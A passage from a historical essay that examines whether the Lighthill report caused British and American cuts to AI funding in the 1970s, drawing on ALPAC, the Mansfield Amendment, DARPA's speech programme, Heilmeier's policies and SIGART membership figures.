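Lighthill did not accept that he had done damage. He told Kingman in November that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He thought the report had created an atmosphere in which the university could let the main work proceed while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He said the university's principal at the time and the previous principal would agree.

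Part of this is plausible, because Howe also describes a quarrelsome school that was replaced by a single department, which produced good research. But Lighthill was defending his own record, and a department with four academic staff in 1979 was flourishing only in a limited sense. He also claimed that the difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Gregory left in 1970, before the report, so it did not cause his departure.

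Four years later, in an interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill described his purpose more openly, saying that he had been "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. Michie thought Lighthill had misunderstood AI, which Michie regarded as the place where the studies of computation and thought meet. Michie was also replying to Martin Lam, who had argued that AI was too large worldwide for Lighthill's pessimism to have been self-fulfilling. Michie conceded that cuts in Britain might not have held back AI in America or Japan, but asked what comfort that was to the British.

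### The Alvey programme

The British government returned to funding AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which paid for joint projects between companies and universities. The programme was a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build a new kind of computer. Research from the years of low funding indirectly helped to restore support, since, according to Howe, Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese plans.

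Howe also credits the success of expert systems with dispelling the report's bad effects by the time Alvey began. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge to practical tasks such as diagnosing faults. Their success was partly consistent with Lighthill's views, since he had praised DENDRAL, an expert system.

The Edinburgh department grew quickly from 4 academic staff to 15. In July 1983 Howe launched the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute to help companies use AI. It employed about twenty technical staff, and its annual turnover reached nearly £1 million over its first ten years.

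The officials who ran Alvey avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie took this as proof that they were still afraid of Lighthill's verdict. He complained that the new label left little room for machine learning, in which he had a strong interest. Howe, by contrast, explains the similar term "knowledge-based systems" as a name for work that combined AI with computer science and engineering. Both may be right, since an accurate name could also have made the work easier to fund.

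Alvey also paid for research on recognising ordinary speech, which Lighthill had specifically dismissed. From 1984 the programme gave Edinburgh's new Centre for Speech Technology Research major funding over five years to build a system that could recognise continuous speech as people spoke.

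## What caused the American cuts, and did the field shrink?

American agencies began cutting funding for one part of AI seven years before the Lighthill report appeared. Later cuts had other causes, most of which also predated 1973.

### ALPAC and machine translation

In April 1964 the US government set up ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, to assess research on machine translation. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh names its sponsors as the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA. The government wanted quick English translations of Russian documents and scientific reports, and it spent about $20 million trying to get computers to produce them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the seven-member committee.

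The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The finding was especially damaging because the agencies could keep hiring translators. Most AI research did not face such a direct comparison, because the government did not pay people to do the tasks it studied, such as stacking blocks or proving elementary theorems.

American funding for machine translation then dried up, which Haigh blames partly on the field's dependence on a few sponsors. But ALPAC had not reviewed the rest of AI, and it called for more basic research on language and computers. ARPA's main AI laboratories kept growing. The National Research Council records that IPTO raised Stanford's allocation in 1965, which paid for better computers and five large team projects, and that SRI's AI centre emerged in 1966, the year of the ALPAC report. The report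 was a disaster for machine translation researchers, but it is hard to see it as the start of a winter for AI as a whole.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment affected a much wider range of research. It required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct and apparent military purpose. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought the department had grown too powerful and should leave basic science to civilian agencies such as the NSF. Congress dropped the requirement a year later, but the department had already changed its policies to comply and did not change them back.

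Some of the department's basic research programmes in computer science moved to the NSF as a result, according to the National Research Council. Within ARPA, the amendment mainly changed how officials defended their spending. Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, later recalled that it created a lot of paperwork and made him add development projects to justify the research. His office emphasised possible uses over theory when it described its AI work to Congress. The council adds that the amendment and the mood behind it encouraged some members of Congress to question why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers.

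Both the law and ARPA's change of name came before the Lighthill report, which Lighthill wrote in July 1972. The National Research Council identifies the law as Public Law 91-121, passed on 19 November 1969, and Nilsson dates the new name to 23 March 1972. Haigh instead dates both changes to 1973, which would make them coincide with the report's publication.

### DARPA's speech programme

Roberts started the speech understanding programme in 1971 against expert advice. Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, also led a National Academy of Sciences committee that opposed the project. Roberts remembered Pierce saying that a computer could never understand human speech. In 1969, Pierce had published a scornful letter about researchers who thought they could build a flexible system for recognising continuous speech.

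Roberts originally wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, persuaded him to accept the much easier goal of handling 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to this goal and may have exceeded it. But according to the National Research Council, nobody had worked out in advance exactly how to test the systems, so DARPA's managers and the researchers could argue about whether the programme had succeeded.

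DARPA's refusal to fund a second five years of speech research was a loss to the laboratories involved. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who had founded IPTO in 1962, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough demonstration. Others blamed the agency for imposing short-term goals on an immature field. Both explanations concern the programme itself, and neither requires any influence from Britain. Speech research continued elsewhere, notably at IBM, and DARPA funded it on a large scale again from 1984.

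### Heilmeier's questions

Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. The agency attached few conditions. A new director could therefore affect much of the field, and George Heilmeier, who took over at the turn of 1975, had very different ideas. He was an electronics engineer who had developed liquid crystal displays at RCA before moving to the Pentagon.

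In an interview about his time at DARPA, Heilmeier (2007) listed the questions that he and his staff called "the Catechism" and asked about every project. Researchers had to explain without jargon what they were trying to do, how people did it already, and what was new about their approach. They had to say what difference it would make to national security if they succeeded beyond their wildest dreams. They also had to describe the risks, the cost, the time needed and the "midterm and final exams" by which DARPA could judge their progress.

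Heilmeier asked everyone these questions, but they were harder for AI researchers to answer than for most. The National Research Council points out that AI's goals, such as making a machine that thinks or learns, are often so general that progress towards them is difficult to measure. Heilmeier also read every funding order before signing it, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing.

Heilmeier recalled that AI researchers at first told him that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money. He thought some of their work was fine, but complained that they sent him neither progress reports nor interesting proposals. He gave them military problems, including identifying a Morse code operator from the way he tapped the key and automating the reading of underwater sound recordings, which a few Navy experts could interpret by eye. In return, he said, DARPA continued to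 fund basic research. He was describing his own success thirty years later, and the researchers may have found the bargain less fair.

Licklider, who was running IPTO for a second time, described the dispute as it happened in a long message to leading AI researchers, including McCarthy, Newell and Nilsson, on 2 April 1975. He warned that Heilmeier was pressing IPTO hard to redirect university AI research towards real defence problems. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years. When defence officials were asked what the country had gained from it, Licklider wrote, most said they did not know, or even that it had gained nothing.

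According to Licklider, Heilmeier wanted to keep the total AI budget at the previous year's level for the time being, but it would also have to cover applied work. He wanted agencies such as the NSF to take over basic AI research or at least pay a larger share. American prices rose by about 9% in 1975, so a level budget was a cut in real terms. Researchers who wanted to do basic work therefore had good reason to feel poorer, even though DARPA was not abandoning AI.

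McCarthy soon experienced this policy. On 25 August 1975, an ARPA official sent him a first reaction to Stanford's latest proposal. Stanford had asked for considerably more money than the agency had available, and headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because research on understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems. The official was much happier with the section on computer vision, which Stanford had reoriented. The message shows that ARPA now judged parts of the same laboratory's research separately, according to their military use.

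Moravec's story that DARPA staff wanted to teach some researchers a lesson is harsher than anything in these messages. He was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s and could well have heard about such a threat. But a threat does not show how DARPA actually set its budget, and Licklider's message describes a plan to redirect the work while avoiding damage to the field where possible.

AI's total loss of funding is hard to estimate because the National Research Council gives yearly figures for federal AI spending only from 1984, after the supposed winter had ended. Figures for the larger budgets that included AI suggest that funding began to tighten before Lighthill wrote. DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. IPTO's budget stagnated under Heilmeier, and the share that went to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the decade to 42%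 in fiscal year 1980. These figures include networking and other computing research, so AI could have done better or worse than the average.

The recovery is easier to measure. In 1984 DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research and another $56 million on applied AI research. Spending on basic research alone was several times the yearly average implied by Licklider's $50 million, while prices had only about doubled since 1975. Much of the new applied money came from the Strategic Computing Program, a plan announced in 1983 to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers.

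### Did American officials act on Lighthill's report?

American researchers read the report. McCarthy reviewed it, and Nilsson and ten others wrote to the SRC about it. American officials may have read it too. Before he ran DARPA, Heilmeier was the Pentagon's assistant director for electronics, physical sciences and computers, so a critical survey of AI would have been relevant to his job.

But officials can read a critical report without acting on it. A committee of his own country's National Academy had given Roberts a negative opinion on speech recognition, and he started the programme anyway. Officials can also cite a report to support a decision they have already made. To show that Lighthill changed American policy, a historian would need evidence that someone made a decision because of his report, such as a memorandum ordering a review or explaining a cut.

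The closest thing to evidence that the Lighthill report influenced American decisions is the National Research Council's account of the American Study Group. If the report prompted that panel, it affected at least one American decision, even if the panel would have criticised AI anyway. But the council does not give the panel's date, name its members or cite its report. Fleck, the only source the council cites for the effect on DARPA, may have been right, but his claim needs support from the Pentagon's own records.

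Lighthill could plausibly have influenced DARPA's cuts to robotics, since that was the work he had attacked most strongly. But SRI's experimental robot, Shakey, would also have been hard to defend to an agency that wanted military results soon, so we can't tell from the cut alone which argument persuaded DARPA.

Licklider's message of April 1975 is probably the best evidence that the Lighthill report did not have a large effect on the American cuts. He explained at length why AI was in trouble at ARPA, citing Heilmeier's views, complaints from military offices, pressure from Congress and the lack of obvious results, but he did not mention Lighthill. He was also asking the researchers for help in answering the critics. If officials had been using the report against them, he would have had a strong reason to say so, particularly to McCarthy, who had debated Lighthill on television. The omission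 is not conclusive, because the report could have influenced Heilmeier or his colleagues a year or two earlier.

In a later interview, Heilmeier explained his dispute with AI researchers without mentioning Lighthill, though the interviewer did not ask about Lighthill. Newell (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, discussed Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, especially on speech recognition. The interview's abstract does not mention Lighthill either, but it covers only the main topics.

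Amarel's denial that the report had any effect in America deserves more weight than a casual remark because he was one of the researchers to whom Licklider sent his warning in 1975, and he later worked inside the agency. He founded the computer science programme at Rutgers University in the early 1970s and became IPTO's director in 1985 (Amarel, 1989). However, he was not an official when the report supposedly had its influence, so he could have missed a discussion within the Pentagon.

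On this evidence, Lighthill may have strengthened doubts that American officials already had, but there is no good reason to think he caused the changes of 1975. The Vietnam War, the demand for military relevance and Heilmeier's approach to management explain those changes well enough.

### Did the number of AI researchers fall?

Haigh examines whether there was a winter by using the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI that enthusiasts founded in 1966 within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART's bulletin was the main source of news and research abstracts in the 1970s, so people leaving the field would have had little reason to keep paying for membership.

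SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 23% a year over those five years, compared with about 19% a year over the previous four. The group grew faster during what should have been the worst part of the winter than it had before the Lighthill report.

The general growth of computing does not explain this increase. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, or under 5% a year. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. These figures imply that at most about one in forty did in 1969.

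Haigh also looked at how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in Google's collection of English-language books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which many histories call a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and grew steadily until 1980. Over the same period, references to the related subjects of cybernetics and automata declined sharply. This is weaker evidence than the membership figures because books take years to write and publish, and a book attacking AI uses the phrase as often as one praising it. Haigh mentions a series of books that criticised the field's promises.

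The attendance figures also don't show whether attendance dipped after 1973, because they compare the nearly 1,000 registrants at the 1977 conference with the field's ten pioneers twenty-one years earlier. Better evidence of the field's health is that American researchers founded their own national organisation, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in 1979. Lee Erman, who chaired SIGART, explained that a special interest group needed the ACM's approval for budgets, publications and conferences, while a national scientific organisation needed far more independence. Researchers in a shrinking field would be less likely to have this problem.

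Haigh's figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest in AI, but they don't measure funding, which could have fallen while membership grew. A student or a curious programmer could join SIGART without having a grant or a job in AI. Membership could have grown partly because universities were teaching more computer science, even while DARPA was making life harder for established researchers. The figures also don't separate British members from the rest. Britain had so few AI researchers that its laboratories could have suffered badly without making much difference to SIGART's total.

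Haigh accepts that people at the most visible American laboratories may have suffered. He quotes a later issue of the SIGART bulletin that divided American AI research into a few highly visible sites, many smaller groups, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. The National Research Council describes a similar division in DARPA's funding, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and SRI in the top tier and a second tier that included Rutgers and the universities of Massachusetts, Maryland, Texas and Illinois. A cut at Stanford could therefore be serious for the people there while AI research spread to other universities.

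AI did lose some of its standing within computer science. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the discipline's highest honour, were AI specialists. After Newell and Herbert Simon shared the award in 1975, nobody else in AI won it for nineteen years, while nine theoretical computer scientists did. Haigh connects this to the rise of the mathematical study of algorithms. Awards usually come years after the work they honour, so they are a poor guide to opinion in any particular year, but they suggest that the field could lose prestige while attracting more people.
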